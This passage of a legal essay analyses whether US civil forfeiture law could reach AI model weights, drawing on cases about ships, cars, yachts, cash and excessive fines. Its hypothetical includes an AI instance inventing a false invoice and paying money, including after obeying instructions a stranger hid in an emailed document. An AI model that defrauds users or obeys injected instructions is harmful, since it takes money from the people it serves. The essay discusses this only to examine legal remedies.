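Congress could write a similar law that treats model weights as located at the developer's head office. That location would be roughly accurate for a model that only its developer holds, because engineers at head office can delete a copy in Dublin as easily as one on site. It would be much less convincing for a published model. A computer does not have to consult a registry before running a set of weights, so an order in California would have no effect on a copy in Brazil. If the Ninth Circuit did hold what the Tampa article reports, such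 a law might also be unconstitutional as applied to the Brazilian copy.

A government could try to create a registry, for example by forbidding data centres to run any large model not on an official list. Removing a model from the list would then have some of the effect of cancelling a domain name. But the registry would work by imposing a duty on data-centre operators, and that duty would be in personam.

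### What copying does to a seizure

When the government seizes a ship, nobody else can use it, and scrapping the ship makes that permanent, whoever owned it. The US Coast Guard chased the tanker *Bella 1* across the Atlantic, seized it in January 2026 and took it to Scotland. The Maritime Executive's *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026) reports that the government sold it for $9.1m under a court order, and that a recycler in Bangladesh bought it in October for about $20.8m. A Russian company that says it owns the ship has asked the court to stop the scrapping or order the ship's return.

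Taking a copy of a file has no such effect. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded a password that one of them typed, and used it to download data from computers in Russia. In *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), a federal judge held that the download was not a seizure under the Fourth Amendment because the owners could still use their data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has since argued that copying should count as a seizure because it gives the government control of the information as evidence. His argument makes sense for evidence, which the police only need to have, but it does not help a plaintiff who wants a model to stop, because copying the weights does not take them away from anyone else.

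Cryptocurrency is also digital, but seizing it is more like seizing a ship. According to the Tampa article, federal agents often email a warrant to an exchange abroad, which then moves the customer's tokens to an address the government controls. The article argues that a court may have no power to issue such a warrant, but it accepts that the transfer largely solves the problem of control for the forfeiture case that follows. The shared ledger records each token at only one address, so the customer no longer has it after the transfer. If the exchange instead emailed the government a file of model weights, the exchange would still have a copy.

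To seize weights effectively, a court must therefore take or delete a copy and make sure that no other copy remains with anyone who might run it. How hard that is depends on who holds the weights.

Suppose first that the small company keeps all four files in the United States and has never shared them. A forfeiture court can order seizures in other districts, so the data centres could be in different states, whereas a ship-style arrest would stop at the district boundary. The files are probably property, and the company's access records should show where they are. A marshal could remove the storage devices and have the servers shut down, which would also clear the weights from memory. But he would depend on the company to list every copy honestly. An engineer could keep one on a drive at home, and the court might not learn of it until the model started paying invoices again.

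If the company instead keeps two of the files in Ireland and Singapore, an American court has actual control of neither. Under *Meza*, the government would need help from both countries, because if only one helped, a complete copy would keep running. The D.C. Circuit's rule would let the court order the foreign files forfeited, but the order would have effect only as far as the foreign governments enforced it. A judge with power over the company could more easily order its staff in California to delete the files remotely. That would be an order against a person rather than a thing, and the company would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed.

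Proceeding against the thing helps most when weights have been stolen. Suppose officers find a copy on a rented server in Virginia, in an account opened under a false name. They don't know who the thief is, so there is nobody to sue, but the server is in the court's district and the government can proceed against the copy. The robbed company can also seek a seizure under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. In extraordinary circumstances, the Act lets a federal judge order officers to seize property without warning the thief, if this is necessary to stop a trade secret from spreading. The court must then keep any seized storage device off the internet, unless both sides agree to connect it, until a hearing that is normally held within seven days. Congress evidently understood that a thief with a network connection could make the seizure pointless. However, the Act protects the owner of the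 secret and would not help a trading firm that had lost money to the stolen model. The officers also can't know whether the thief made another copy before they arrived.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, they may no longer be a trade secret and may not be protected by copyright, though each downloaded file may still be somebody's property. If 10,000 people have the model and officers seize 9,999 copies, the last holder can replace them all in an afternoon. A court could order a website to stop offering the file, which would slow new downloads. It could also reach some of the people already running the model, because a large one needs expensive chips and data centres are harder to hide than files. But seizing the chips would also stop any other work running on them, and their owner could download the weights again and run them on other machines.

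## What the government must prove to forfeit property

Officers who find a stolen model on a rented server in Virginia control one copy, but the government does not yet own it. To take title, the government must prove that somebody committed a crime and that the copy is connected to the crime in a way that makes it forfeitable by statute.

Forfeiture has three main grounds. Contraband is property that nobody may lawfully possess, such as heroin or counterfeit money. Proceeds are whatever the offender gained from the crime, including things he bought with the money. An instrument is something he used to commit the crime, such as a smuggler's boat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015), legislatures traditionally attached forfeiture to crimes that cost the government revenue, such as smuggling, and to supposed threats to public health or morals, such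 as gambling. Later statutes added very profitable crimes.

Model weights could come under any of these grounds. They would be proceeds if a thief had stolen them, or if an embezzler had paid for the training with stolen money. They would be contraband if Congress made it illegal to hold certain models without a licence, which it has not done for ordinary ones. In the case of the false invoice at the trading firm, the government would most naturally argue that the weights were the instrument of the fraud. But for most frauds, the general federal forfeiture statute, section 981 of title 18, lets the government take the proceeds and not the tools used to commit them.

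Prosecutors would therefore need a more specific law, such as the one covering personal property used in computer hacking or the one covering property involved in money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice used the laundering provision against the *Amadea*, arguing that people had sent money abroad to promote a breach of sanctions and that the yacht was involved in those payments. If the instance at the trading firm had passed the money through several accounts to hide it, prosecutors might make a similar argument about the weights.

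### Whose offence it is

Civil forfeiture requires an offence but not a conviction, and the false invoice may not be an offence. Wire fraud, the obvious charge, requires that somebody meant to defraud. The statute applies to "whoever" does so, and Congress's definition of that word includes companies as well as individuals but does not mention software. Courts attribute to a company the intent of the people who act for it.

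If an employee of the trading firm told the instance to invent the invoice and pay his cousin, he committed the fraud and the AI was his tool. The same goes for a stranger who hid an instruction in an emailed document, expecting the instance to read and obey it. An engineer at the AI company who saw the model invent invoices in testing and released it anyway may have been careless, but carelessness is not fraud. And if the model invented the invoice and no one wanted or expected it to, there was probably no fraud under current law. The government would then have no ground for forfeiture, even if the company's logs clearly showed what the instance did.

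The ship cases don't fill this gap. In *The Palmyra* the government did not have to convict the crew, but its case still rested on what the crew had done. Early customs law came closer, because an importer could lose his goods over a false declaration. But Justice Gorsuch noted in *Culley v. Marshall*, a 2024 case about seized cars, that some statutes spared an owner who proved that the violation "proceeded from accident or mistake". That exception seems likely to cover an invoice that no human intended.

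Congress could create an offence that does not require intent, as it has for selling adulterated food. It could also make it a crime to keep running a model after an official warning. Under either law, the offender would be a person or a company, so nobody would have to decide whether an AI can intend anything.

### The burden of proof

Section 983 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2000, sets the rules for most federal civil forfeiture cases. The government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the employee arranged the false invoice, the government has proved the fraud. A criminal jury that thought the same would have to acquit him, because a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

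An acquittal does not bar forfeiture either. In *United States v. One Assortment of 89 Firearms* (1984), the Supreme Court let the government proceed against a man's guns after a jury had acquitted him of dealing in firearms without a licence.

Prosecutors can also begin with less evidence than they will need at trial. Section 983 bars courts from dismissing a complaint because prosecutors lacked adequate evidence when they filed it, and it lets prosecutors use evidence they gather later. This would help prosecutors in a case over an AI system, because the company would probably hold most of the records.

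The rules before 2000 favoured the government much more. It only had to show probable cause, and the owner then had to prove that the property was not forfeitable.

| | Civil forfeiture before 2000 | Civil forfeiture under section 983 | Criminal forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the crime | Probable cause, which the owner must then rebut | More likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
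| Link between an instrument and the crime | Probable cause, which the owner must then rebut | A substantial connection, more likely than not | Usually more likely than not |
| Innocent owners | A defence under some statutes | A general defence, with exceptions | May claim their interest after the conviction |

### Innocent owners

The leading case on innocent owners is *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974). A company had leased a yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico, and the authorities there found marijuana on board. Justice Douglas complained in dissent that, as far as the Court knew, they had found only one cigarette. Nobody suggested that the leasing company had known about the marijuana, but the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture. Justice Brennan's majority opinion suggested that an owner might have a constitutional defence if he had not known about the crime and had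 done everything he reasonably could to prevent it.

The Court did not take up that suggestion in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996). John Bennis had sex with a prostitute in a Pontiac that he and his wife, Tina, had recently bought for $600. Michigan took the car as a public nuisance, and Tina Bennis asked for the value of her half. The Court ruled against her five to four, holding that the Constitution did not require Michigan to protect an innocent owner.

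Congress has been more generous to owners. Under section 983, a person who owned the property at the time of the offence keeps her interest if she did not know about the illegal conduct, or if she did all she reasonably could to stop it once she learned of it. Telling the police and withdrawing the offender's permission to use the property both count in her favour. Someone who acquired the property later must normally have paid for it without reason to suspect that it was forfeitable. The owner must prove all this, and the defence does not cover contraband.

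The small AI company would have a good defence after the first false invoice if it did not know anything was wrong. But its tests might have shown that the model invents an invoice once in every 10,000 jobs. The company would then have known that this would happen to some customer, but not that it had happened at the trading firm. A court could reasonably hold that only knowledge of the particular incident counts. After a second invoice, the company would have to explain what it had done about the first. Suspending the forty instances and calling the police would probably be enough, but apologising to the customer would not.

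If an innocent owner has only a share of the property, the court can divide the property, have her paid for her share, or let her keep the whole subject to a government lien. The law counts someone with a lease or a mortgage as an owner, so a bank that had lent money against the weights could use the innocent-owner defence. So could a university running its own copy, if the government proceeded against that copy.

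Section 983 does not apply to forfeitures under customs and tax law, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or a 1917 law on illegal exports. Officials trying to stop the export of model weights might well use one of these excluded laws. The owner would then have an innocent-owner defence only if that law provided one, and after *Bennis* she could not rely on the Constitution for one.

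### Release before trial

Under section 983, an owner can ask for her property back before trial if the seizure is causing substantial hardship, for example by closing her business. She must have enough ties to the community to assure the court that the property will still be there at trial, and her hardship must outweigh the risk that it will disappear. If the agency does not return the property within 15 days, she can petition a court, which normally has another 30 days to decide.

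The small company would easily show hardship, since it has only one model to sell. But the right to release does not apply if somebody is likely to use the property for more crimes. Release on a bond in an ordinary ship arrest has no such exception. This exception may be the most useful part of section 983 for anyone who wants to stop a dangerous model, though it would not cover a model that was likely to cause harm without anyone breaking the law.

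### Whether notice must come first

The leasing company in *Calero-Toledo* also complained that police had taken the yacht without warning. The Supreme Court held that the seizure met the conditions it had listed in *Fuentes*. The seizure prevented further illegal use of the yacht, a warning would have let somebody sail the yacht away or hide it, and government officials had decided to seize it.

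The government has less need to seize a house without warning than a ship, because a house cannot be moved out of reach. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), police in Hawaii had found 89 pounds of marijuana in a man's home, and he had pleaded guilty to a drug offence. More than four years later, federal officers seized the house and land without telling him first. The Supreme Court held that, except in an emergency, the government must give the owner notice and a hearing before it seizes real property (land and buildings). Until then, it can deter buyers by putting its claim on the public record. Congress has since passed a law that generally prevents the government from seizing real property until a court has ordered the forfeiture.

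The Court confirmed the different rule for movable property in *Culley*. Halima Culley had bought a car for her son to use at college. Alabama police stopped him, found marijuana and a loaded handgun, and took the car. Culley got it back 20 months later as an innocent owner. She argued that a judge should have decided early on whether the police could keep the car during the case. According to Justia's *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), officials may seize property at once if someone could otherwise remove, destroy or conceal it. They must then give the owner a timely forfeiture hearing, but need not hold a separate hearing before it.

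Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the six-justice majority, pointed out that Culley had caused much of the delay herself by waiting more than a year and a half to raise her defence. To decide whether a hearing is timely, courts consider how long the delay was, why it happened, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing, and whether the delay harmed them. Justice Sotomayor dissented because the majority had held that the Constitution never requires the earlier hearing. She would have decided only which legal test applied and left the lower courts to apply it to each forfeiture system.

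Under this rule, model weights fall in the same category as the yacht and the car. Copying a 500-gigabyte file over a 10-gigabit connection takes less than seven minutes, so a company with a week's notice could make 1,500 copies. A court would very probably let the government seize the files before giving notice, if they were within reach and the government had a ground for forfeiture.

But the argument from mobility holds only if the seizure will stop the property from escaping. If the company already has a copy abroad, a surprise raid in California gains much less and still cuts off the pupil and the tenant without a hearing. A judge could instead order the company not to copy or move the files. Section 983 allows a temporary restraining order without notice, for up to 14 days, if a warning would put the property at risk. Such an order seems the better first step against a company with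 a known office and something to lose, though it works only if the company obeys and would be useless against an unidentified thief.

The choice of res can also affect whether the owner gets a warning. If the government proceeded against a data centre as a building, it would have to give the owner notice first. If it proceeded against the servers inside, it could argue that it didn't have to give advance notice because they were movable, even though either action would stop the same model.

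Slow hearings could also hurt an AI company more than they hurt most owners. In *United States v. $8,850* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted an 18-month delay before the government filed a forfeiture case over undeclared cash. The cash lost little value in that time. If an AI company won its case and got its weights back after 18 months, its customers might already have moved to newer models.

### When forfeiture is an excessive fine

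The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, but it was long unclear whether this limited civil forfeiture. Richard Austin sold two grams of cocaine at his body shop in South Dakota. After he pleaded guilty, the government brought a civil case against the shop and his mobile home. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the ban on excessive fines covers a civil forfeiture if it is at least partly a punishment. The Court rejected the government's argument that forfeiture was exempt because it also served remedial purposes, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group.

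The Court did not settle how to tell when a forfeiture is excessive. Justice Scalia thought judges should ask how closely the property was connected to the crime and ignore its value. On his view, the government could take a drug dealer's scales even if they were made of gold.

Five years later, *United States v. Bajakajian* concerned a traveller who had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in undeclared cash. The Court held that a forfeiture must not be grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence, and it would not let the government keep all the money. *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) applied the excessive fines clause to the states. Tyson Timbs had sold $225 worth of heroin, and Indiana sought to forfeit his $42,000 Land Rover. The maximum fine for his offence was $10,000, according to *A new Eighth Amendment controversy heads to the Supreme Court* (Bomboy, 2026). The NZ Herald's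 *Expensive brew* reports that Indiana's highest court let Timbs keep the vehicle in 2021.

In *Jouppi v. Alaska* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court is considering whether a court may measure the gravity of an offence in the abstract or must consider what the particular defendant did. In 2012 Ken Jouppi, an air-taxi pilot, was about to fly a passenger from Fairbanks to Beaver, an Alaskan village that bans alcohol. State troopers found 72 cans of beer in her luggage, including a six-pack in plain view. A jury convicted Jouppi of a misdemeanour, and Alaska law required him to forfeit his $95,000 Cessna. This is a criminal forfeiture, but the excessive fines clause applies to civil cases too.

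At the argument on 1 December 2026, Alaska's lawyer went further and defended something close to Justice Scalia's view. He said that taking the instrument of a crime is "inherently proportional" (KNBA, *Supreme Court mulls seizure of Cessna used to transport beer*, 2026). Justice Kagan saw "rough justice" in the idea that a person who uses a thing in a crime loses it. Justice Gorsuch objected that a state could then take a speeding driver's Bugatti. Justice Thomas asked about a driver with a joint or two in his truck, and the state's lawyer replied that a vehicle becomes a "classic instrumentality" when somebody uses it to carry drugs to another person (Gooding, *Clarence Thomas Skeptical of Plane Seizure Over Beer*, 2026). The law professor Ilya Somin calls the state's argument "dubious and dangerous" in *Thoughts on Today's Supreme Court Excessive Fines Clause Oral Argument* (2026).

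Reporters disagreed about how the oral argument went. CBS News' *Supreme Court weighs seizure of Alaska pilot's plane over beer on board* (2026) describes both conservative and liberal justices as sceptical of Jouppi, while NPR's *Supreme Court justices seem split over fine for a beer-carrying plane* (2026) describes the justices as deeply divided. Several justices discussed sending the case back to Alaska, and KNBA expects no ruling for months.

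The answer could decide whether the government may forfeit an expensive model over a modest crime. Suppose the small company's weights are worth $20m and a court treats them as the instrument of a $40,000 wire fraud. The maximum fine for a company convicted of wire fraud is generally $500,000, so the forfeiture would be forty times the maximum fine. In Jouppi's case, the plane was worth 9.5 times the maximum fine. Under Alaska's argument, neither ratio would matter, and forfeiture would depend only on whether the weights were the instrument of the crime.

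Even the company's loss is hard to value. If the government took one of its four files, the company could replace it for the price of some storage. If the government took all four, the company would lose the $20m. Forfeiting one file would be easy to justify under the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, but it would not stop the model, because the company would still have the other three.

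### The dispute over civil forfeiture's legitimacy

*The Constitutionality of Civil Forfeiture* (2016), by the law professor Caleb Nelson, is the main historical defence of civil forfeiture. Nelson argues that it is hard to say the Constitution forbids these proceedings, because American governments have used them since the founding without a criminal conviction or the safeguards of a criminal trial. The *Culley* majority cites him on the Collection Act of 1789, under which customs officers could seize ships and goods and hold them until the forfeiture trial, unless the owner posted a bond to recover them earlier.

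Early statutes let the Treasury Secretary return property taken in such seizures to owners who had not meant to break the law, a power known as remission. The scholar Kevin Arlyck found that officials were "exceedingly liberal" with it, granting relief in the overwhelming majority of the cases that came to them. This finding does not refute Nelson, since the government had the power to forfeit and Congress chose to soften that power. But it weakens any claim that the founders accepted forfeiture in its modern, harsher form.

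Justice Thomas raised similar doubts in *Leonard v. Texas* (2017). Police stopped Lisa Leonard's son and found a safe in his car containing $201,100 and a bill of sale. Leonard said the money was hers, from the sale of a house, but the Texas courts let the state keep it. Thomas agreed that the Supreme Court should not hear her appeal, because she had not made her constitutional argument in the lower courts. But he doubted that history could justify modern practice. He wrote that early forfeiture was narrower, and that the government often needed it because it could not reach an owner overseas. He also thought that agencies that keep what they seize have strong incentives to seize more.

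Gorsuch developed these doubts in his *Culley* opinion, which Thomas joined. He accepted that officials could take a ship used for piracy but asked why the government should proceed against property when the wrongdoer is within the court's power. In her dissent, Sotomayor noted that in 32 states and the federal system, money from forfeitures goes to the budgets of the agencies that carry them out. She described allegations that Detroit owners must pay $900 to recover a seized car the first time and $2,700 the third time.

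Nelson seems to have the stronger historical argument on the narrow point that forfeiture requires no conviction. Thomas and Gorsuch are more persuasive about the reasons for the old rule, and those reasons apply far better to some AI cases than to others. Early courts could not reach foreign smugglers, and prosecutors would have much the same trouble with a thief who rents a server under a false name, but they could sue or charge an AI company in San Francisco directly. Under a law like Alabama's, which lets a police agency keep forfeited property for its own use or sell it, the agency could also have a large financial incentive to call a valuable model an instrument of crime.

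Federal reform has stalled despite support from both parties. The Fifth Amendment Integrity Restoration Act, or FAIR Act, would raise the government's burden of proof to clear and convincing evidence, according to *Forfeiture Reform*, a page by the criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL. The government would also have to prove that the owner intentionally used the property in the offence, knowingly consented to that use or was wilfully blind to it. A House committee unanimously approved an earlier version, according to the Institute for Justice's *House Judiciary Committee Moves Forfeiture Reform Forward* (2023), but it did not become law. Members introduced the current House bill in February 2026, and BillTrack50's *FAIR Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as still in committee. If the bill passed, the government could rarely forfeit a developer's weights under section 983 because of a customer's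 crime.

### Which object was the means

When the government says that property was an instrument, section 983 requires it to prove "a substantial connection between the property and the offense". The connection was easy to describe in Jouppi's case because he had one plane and the beer was in it. In the case of the trading firm's invoice, if an employee did order the fraud, the court must then decide what property he used to commit it.

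The weights produced every word of the false invoice, so prosecutors could say he used them. But the weights also produced the pupil's algebra lesson, and the other 2,999 instances had nothing to do with the fraud. In 2013 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to let the government forfeit a family-owned motel where guests had committed a few drug crimes over more than a decade. She found that the government had not proved a substantial connection between the motel and the crimes, and that the owner was innocent in any case. If one instance in 3,000 invents an invoice because a user told it to, the weights are like the motel. They would look more like an instrument of fraud if somebody had trained the model to defraud people, or if most of its work were fraud.

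The next candidate is the deployment, which consists of the forty instances, their shared instructions and their access to the firm's bank account. The connection covers all forty instances if the employee wrote the fraud into the shared instructions, but if he put it into one conversation, the other thirty-nine have no more connection to the fraud than the pupil's does. The court would need the logs to find out where he put it, and would again be choosing among instances, as in an in personam case.

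The smallest set of property the government could seek to forfeit is what only the offending instance used, such as its context, saved memory and bank login. These have the closest connection to the crime, and forfeiting them would harm nobody else. But it would achieve very little, because the employee could start another instance and type the same instruction.

Congress has removed part of this difficulty for money. Under section 984, the government need not identify the particular cash or bank funds involved in an offence. It can take identical property from the same place or account if it starts the case within a year of the offence. The section covers only cash, bearer instruments, bank funds and precious metals, so it does not apply to identical copies of a model, though the same reasoning seems to fit them. An earlier version, limited to money laundering and related offences, also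 covered "other fungible property", which might have included a file with the same hash. Congress replaced that phrase with "precious metals" in 2000.

A broader rule for files would let the government take a second copy in place of the one the employee used. The government would still have to prove that the first copy was an instrument, and the motel's owner would have won on that point. A contraband law would remove the need for that proof, because every unlicensed copy would be forfeitable whatever its instances had done. Congress would then have to say in advance which models nobody may keep.

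## Who may appear to defend the property

The government has to prove its forfeiture case only if somebody comes to court to dispute it and the judge agrees to hear them. Otherwise the judge can enter a default judgment, and the government takes title without a trial. The outcome therefore depends largely on who learns about the case in time and whose interest in the property the law recognises.

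### Notice, claim and answer

Federal forfeiture cases follow Supplemental Rule G. Prosecutors must usually publish a notice of the case in a newspaper or post it on an official government website for at least 30 consecutive days. They must also send the complaint to anyone who, on the facts they know, reasonably appears to be a potential claimant. If the government proceeded against the small AI company's weights, prosecutors would send the complaint to the company and to a bank with a recorded claim on the weights as security for a loan. A relative of the founder who had lent money on the same security under a private agreement would probably have to find the notice on the website.

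The letter sets a deadline, at least 35 days after the government sends it. Someone who gets no letter has 60 days from the first day of an online notice, so a notice posted on 1 March would allow claims until 30 April. The claimant must identify the property, state an interest in it and sign under penalty of perjury, according to *Responsive Pleadings for Civil Asset Forfeiture*, a law firm's guide. An answer to the complaint is due within 21 days of the claim. (The statute quoted in the District Court of the Virgin Islands' *United States v. One 1962 Aero Twin Commander 500B* (2023) allows only 20 days, so a careful lawyer would work to the shorter limit.)

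An owner who appears late may find the property gone. The Russian company that says it owns the tanker *Bella 1* also says it was not given adequate notice, according to PortNews' *Russian firm challenges $9.1m US tanker sale over alleged $20.8m Bangladesh resale*. The court approved the sale in April 2026, but the forfeiture case stayed sealed until August. By the time the company filed on 4 November, the ship had reportedly reached Bangladesh for scrapping. The government replies that the company never owned the tanker and waited months to act.

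Once someone files a claim, prosecutors can send special interrogatories, which are written questions about who the claimant is and how he is connected to the property. He has 21 days to answer. At any time before trial, prosecutors can ask the judge to strike the claim because the claimant broke the filing rules, failed to answer the questions or lacks standing. The judge must decide that request before any motion by the claimant to dismiss the case, so a claimant with a strong argument that nobody committed a crime may never get to make it.

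### The cash in Oak Porcelli's car

A claimant needs both constitutional and statutory standing. Constitutional standing comes from Article III, which limits federal courts to real disputes. It requires a "colorable" (legally plausible) interest in the property, so that losing the property injures the claimant and getting it back would help. Statutory standing requires meeting the conditions set by Congress and the rules, such as filing on time. If the small AI company filed its claim a month late, it would have constitutional standing because the forfeiture would injure it, but the judge could still strike the claim. A competitor with no interest in the property would lack constitutional standing even if it filed correctly and on time.

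The Ninth Circuit considered how much a claimant must prove, and when, in a case about cash found during a traffic stop. In November 2019 a patrol officer stopped Oak Porcelli on a highway near Reno, Nevada, allegedly for following another car too closely. Officers searched his rented SUV and found $1,106,775 in vacuum-sealed plastic bags. The government sought to forfeit the money as drug proceeds, although there is no sign that anyone charged him with a crime over it.

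Porcelli swore that all the money was his. When the government asked how he had got it, he said he had worked in the film industry from about 1995 to 2010 and saved his earnings. He named studios that had funded his projects, linked to his page on the film database IMDb and gave the number of a business account at Chase Bank. He also said that much of the money had never been in a bank. The trial judge found these answers "indistinct and evasive" and offered him another chance to answer, but did not specify what was missing. He added nothing, so she struck his claim and entered a default judgment.

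A three-judge panel upheld that decision in 2025, over a dissent by Judge Bress (Lee and Bress, 2025, *United States of America v. $1,106,775.00 in United States Currency*). *U.S. v. $1.1 Million in Currency* (2025), a blog post on the ruling, agrees with Bress, though it suspects the money was ill-gotten. The post also points out that a claimant who answers such questions risks incriminating himself.

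Eleven judges then reheard the case and unanimously reversed the trial judge on 2 June 2026. In *United States of America v. $1,106,775.00 in United States Currency* (Bress and Sanchez, 2026), Bress, this time writing for the court, explains that an unequivocal claim of ownership is enough at the start of a case. If the government seeks judgment on the papers before trial, the claimant also needs some evidence, and the fact that officers took the property from him may be enough. Porcelli had met both standards.

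Bress accepted that the government could still test Porcelli's story and might show, for example, that he was carrying the money for somebody else. But his answers had given the government plenty to investigate, and it had not followed any of it up. Some of its questions also went too far for the start of a case. In one, it demanded the home, business and mobile numbers of every witness to every transaction through which Porcelli had acquired the money. Bress thought striking a claim at the outset over such answers could shift the burden of proof from the government to the owner.

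Judge Sanchez, joined by two others, wanted the trial judge to decide next whether the search had been legal. If the search was illegal, the government might lose the evidence it needed to link the cash to drugs. Only a party with standing can ask a court to exclude the seized property as evidence, so striking Porcelli's claim had also prevented a challenge to the search.

The decision has already helped another claimant, Lisa Henry. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back another Nevada case, *United States of America v. $204,700.00 in United States Currency* (2026), so that she could give fuller answers to the government's questions.

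An AI company in Porcelli's position would easily show that officers had taken the files from it, but prosecutors' questions might still worry it. If they asked how it had acquired the weights, an honest answer could describe the training data, which copyright owners might use to sue it. The company could object that the details went beyond its relationship to the property, but it could not invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, which companies do not have.

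### Money that belonged to neither party

Porcelli's right to a hearing depended on facts that the government had not yet disproved. But a claimant can lose at the start even if the judge accepts every fact in the claim, as happened to Calidus, a defence company in the United Arab Emirates, in December 2025. Calidus had sent $582,000 to Falcon, a Serbian trading company, at the request of Serbia's state arms manufacturer. A bank in New York blocked the payment on its way through because the U.S. Treasury had identified Falcon as a front for a sanctioned entity. When the government sought to forfeit the money, Calidus claimed to be its legal owner.

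In *United States of America v. $9,781,900.00 of Funds* (2025), Judge Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck Calidus's claim to $582,000. He explained that state law determines what interest a claimant has in property, and federal law determines whether that interest gives the claimant standing. Under New York law, money in the middle of an electronic transfer belongs to neither the sender nor the intended recipient. Calidus therefore did not own the $582,000, even though it had paid the money and Falcon had never received it.

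Moss admitted that the result was odd. In 2022 a federal appeals court had held that victims of Iranian terrorism could collect a judgment from a blocked transfer because they could trace the money to the sanctioned group that had sent it. Creditors can therefore take money because of the sender's connection to it, even when that connection is too weak for the sender to defend the money. Moss distinguished the earlier case because the court there was interpreting a statute about terrorist assets, whereas Calidus had to satisfy the Constitution.

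An interest short of ownership might have been enough, but Calidus mentioned its "financial stake" only in passing, and Moss held that it had not developed the argument. He also held that Calidus could not join the case simply because the government's action had hurt it, since a claimant in an in rem case must have a right in the property.

This ruling could matter a lot for model weights, since courts disagree about whether a file is property. A judge would look to state law and might find that a claimant in New York owned a file that nobody could own in another state. A developer that holds the files and a trade secret in them should have enough of an interest to appear. A customer that has paid for a year's access could, like Calidus, have a loss but no property interest.

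### The yacht *Amadea*

Eduard Khudainatov, who claimed the yacht *Amadea*, had better documents than Porcelli but did worse. His company Millemarin held undisputed legal title. In September 2021, Millemarin agreed to sell the yacht for €225 million to Errigal Marine, a company less than a week old. Once Errigal had paid the first €45 million, it could use the yacht and had to cover the running costs, while Millemarin gave up the right to use it. The full price was paid by the end of October, but Millemarin kept the title.

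The U.S. Department of Justice said the real buyer was Suleiman Kerimov, a billionaire under American sanctions. It cited crew emails about a "new owner", a guest list with Kerimov's name at the top, and a stay of several weeks by his family, during which one of his children asked for structural changes to the yacht.

After a four-day hearing, Judge Ho found that Khudainatov and Millemarin were straw owners. He excluded a written statement from Khudainatov as hearsay, having warned that he was unlikely to consider a statement from a witness the government could not question. The Second Circuit agreed on 1 June 2026 that the two lacked standing, because losing the property does not injure a straw owner. After the sale, Khudainatov's family had stopped using the yacht, and he had no evidence of paying for its insurance. None of his belongings were on board when officials seized it.

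In *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Petition*, Khudainatov's lawyers, Ford and Kutoroff (2026), object that the government never had to prove its case. Its theory required Kerimov to own the yacht, but they say Ho found that his adult relatives, who were not under sanctions, held or exercised the signs of ownership. They argue that a trial should therefore have ended in the government's defeat. SuperyachtNews' *What’s next for Amadea?* reports that the court traced the €225 million to Kerimov's niece, Alisa Gadzhieva, whose company was Errigal. With Khudainatov and Millemarin out of the case and nobody else claiming the yacht, Ho entered a default judgment instead of holding a trial.

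The lawyers have a good point about the outcome, but their argument for their client is weaker. If the niece's company owned the yacht, that company should have filed a claim, and it did not. The Second Circuit expressly said that Ho had not needed to decide whether Kerimov was the owner. The government thus took a yacht once valued at more than $300 million, although no court had found after a contested trial that it belonged to the man under sanctions.

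According to SDNY Blog, the government had spent about $32 million transporting, storing and maintaining the yacht when it asked Ho to make the claimants post a bond of about $25 million during their appeal. The government expected another $10 million in recoverable costs before the appeal ended. Ho refused, although he thought the claimants had not shown that they were likely to win and noted that they had disobeyed his orders. He saw no evidence that they would be unable to pay later, and he did not want the bond to be used to force an opponent to give up. He added that future maintenance costs depended on how quickly the government sold the yacht.

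The Amadea sold for $187 million to Abbas Sajwani, the son of a Dubai property developer, and its upkeep cost an estimated $36 million in total, according to CNBC's *Megayacht Amadea sold for $187 million to Dubai billionaire with Trump ties*. An extension gave Khudainatov until 29 October 2026 to petition the Supreme Court (Supreme Court, *Eduard Yurievich Khudainatov, et al., Applicants v. United States*, 2026). He has now asked the justices to hold that a titleholder can contest a forfeiture, Lyskawa reported on 2 November in *Russian Billionaire Takes Yacht Forfeiture Suit To High Court* (2026).

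Storing weights would cost far less, since they need only a disk in a locked room, so the government would be under less pressure to sell them during an appeal. But the ruling on title should matter to any AI group that keeps its weights in a separate holding company. If another company in the group runs the model, pays for it and collects the revenue, the holding company might have only bare title, and the operating company would be wise to file its own claim.

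### Forfeitures that nobody contests

Many forfeitures never reach a judge, because federal agencies can forfeit cash of any amount, and most other movable property worth up to $500,000, through an administrative process. Under the eCFR's *Notice of administrative forfeiture*, the agency publishes a notice in a newspaper or for 30 days on a government website. If nobody files a claim, the agency takes the property. A valid claim forces the government to go to court or give the property back. Model weights worth $20 million would be too valuable for this process, but one server holding a published model might not be.

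A 2017 review by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the Drug Enforcement Administration had seized more than $4 billion in cash since the 2007 fiscal year and forfeited about $3.2 billion of it administratively. These figures cover only cash seized by one agency, and they do not distinguish owners who stayed away because they were guilty from those who missed the notice or could not afford to contest the forfeiture.

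The cost of a lawyer probably explains why some owners don't appear. In its 2020 survey, the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against civil forfeiture, found a median cash forfeiture of about $1,300 across the 21 states with usable records. It estimated that a lawyer would cost at least $3,000 in a fairly simple state case. On those figures, half the owners would spend more than twice what they could recover. The survey is less informative about federal cases, in which the sums are often larger.

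Federal courts appoint lawyers for claimants in only two situations. A claimant who cannot afford a lawyer has a right to one if the government is trying to take his main home. If he already has an appointed lawyer in a related criminal case, the judge may let that lawyer handle the forfeiture too. A claimant who substantially wins can recover reasonable legal fees from the government, but he has to find a lawyer willing to wait for payment. Unlike an individual, a company cannot appear in federal court without a lawyer, so a start-up that had run out of money could lose its model's weights by default even if it had a complete defence.

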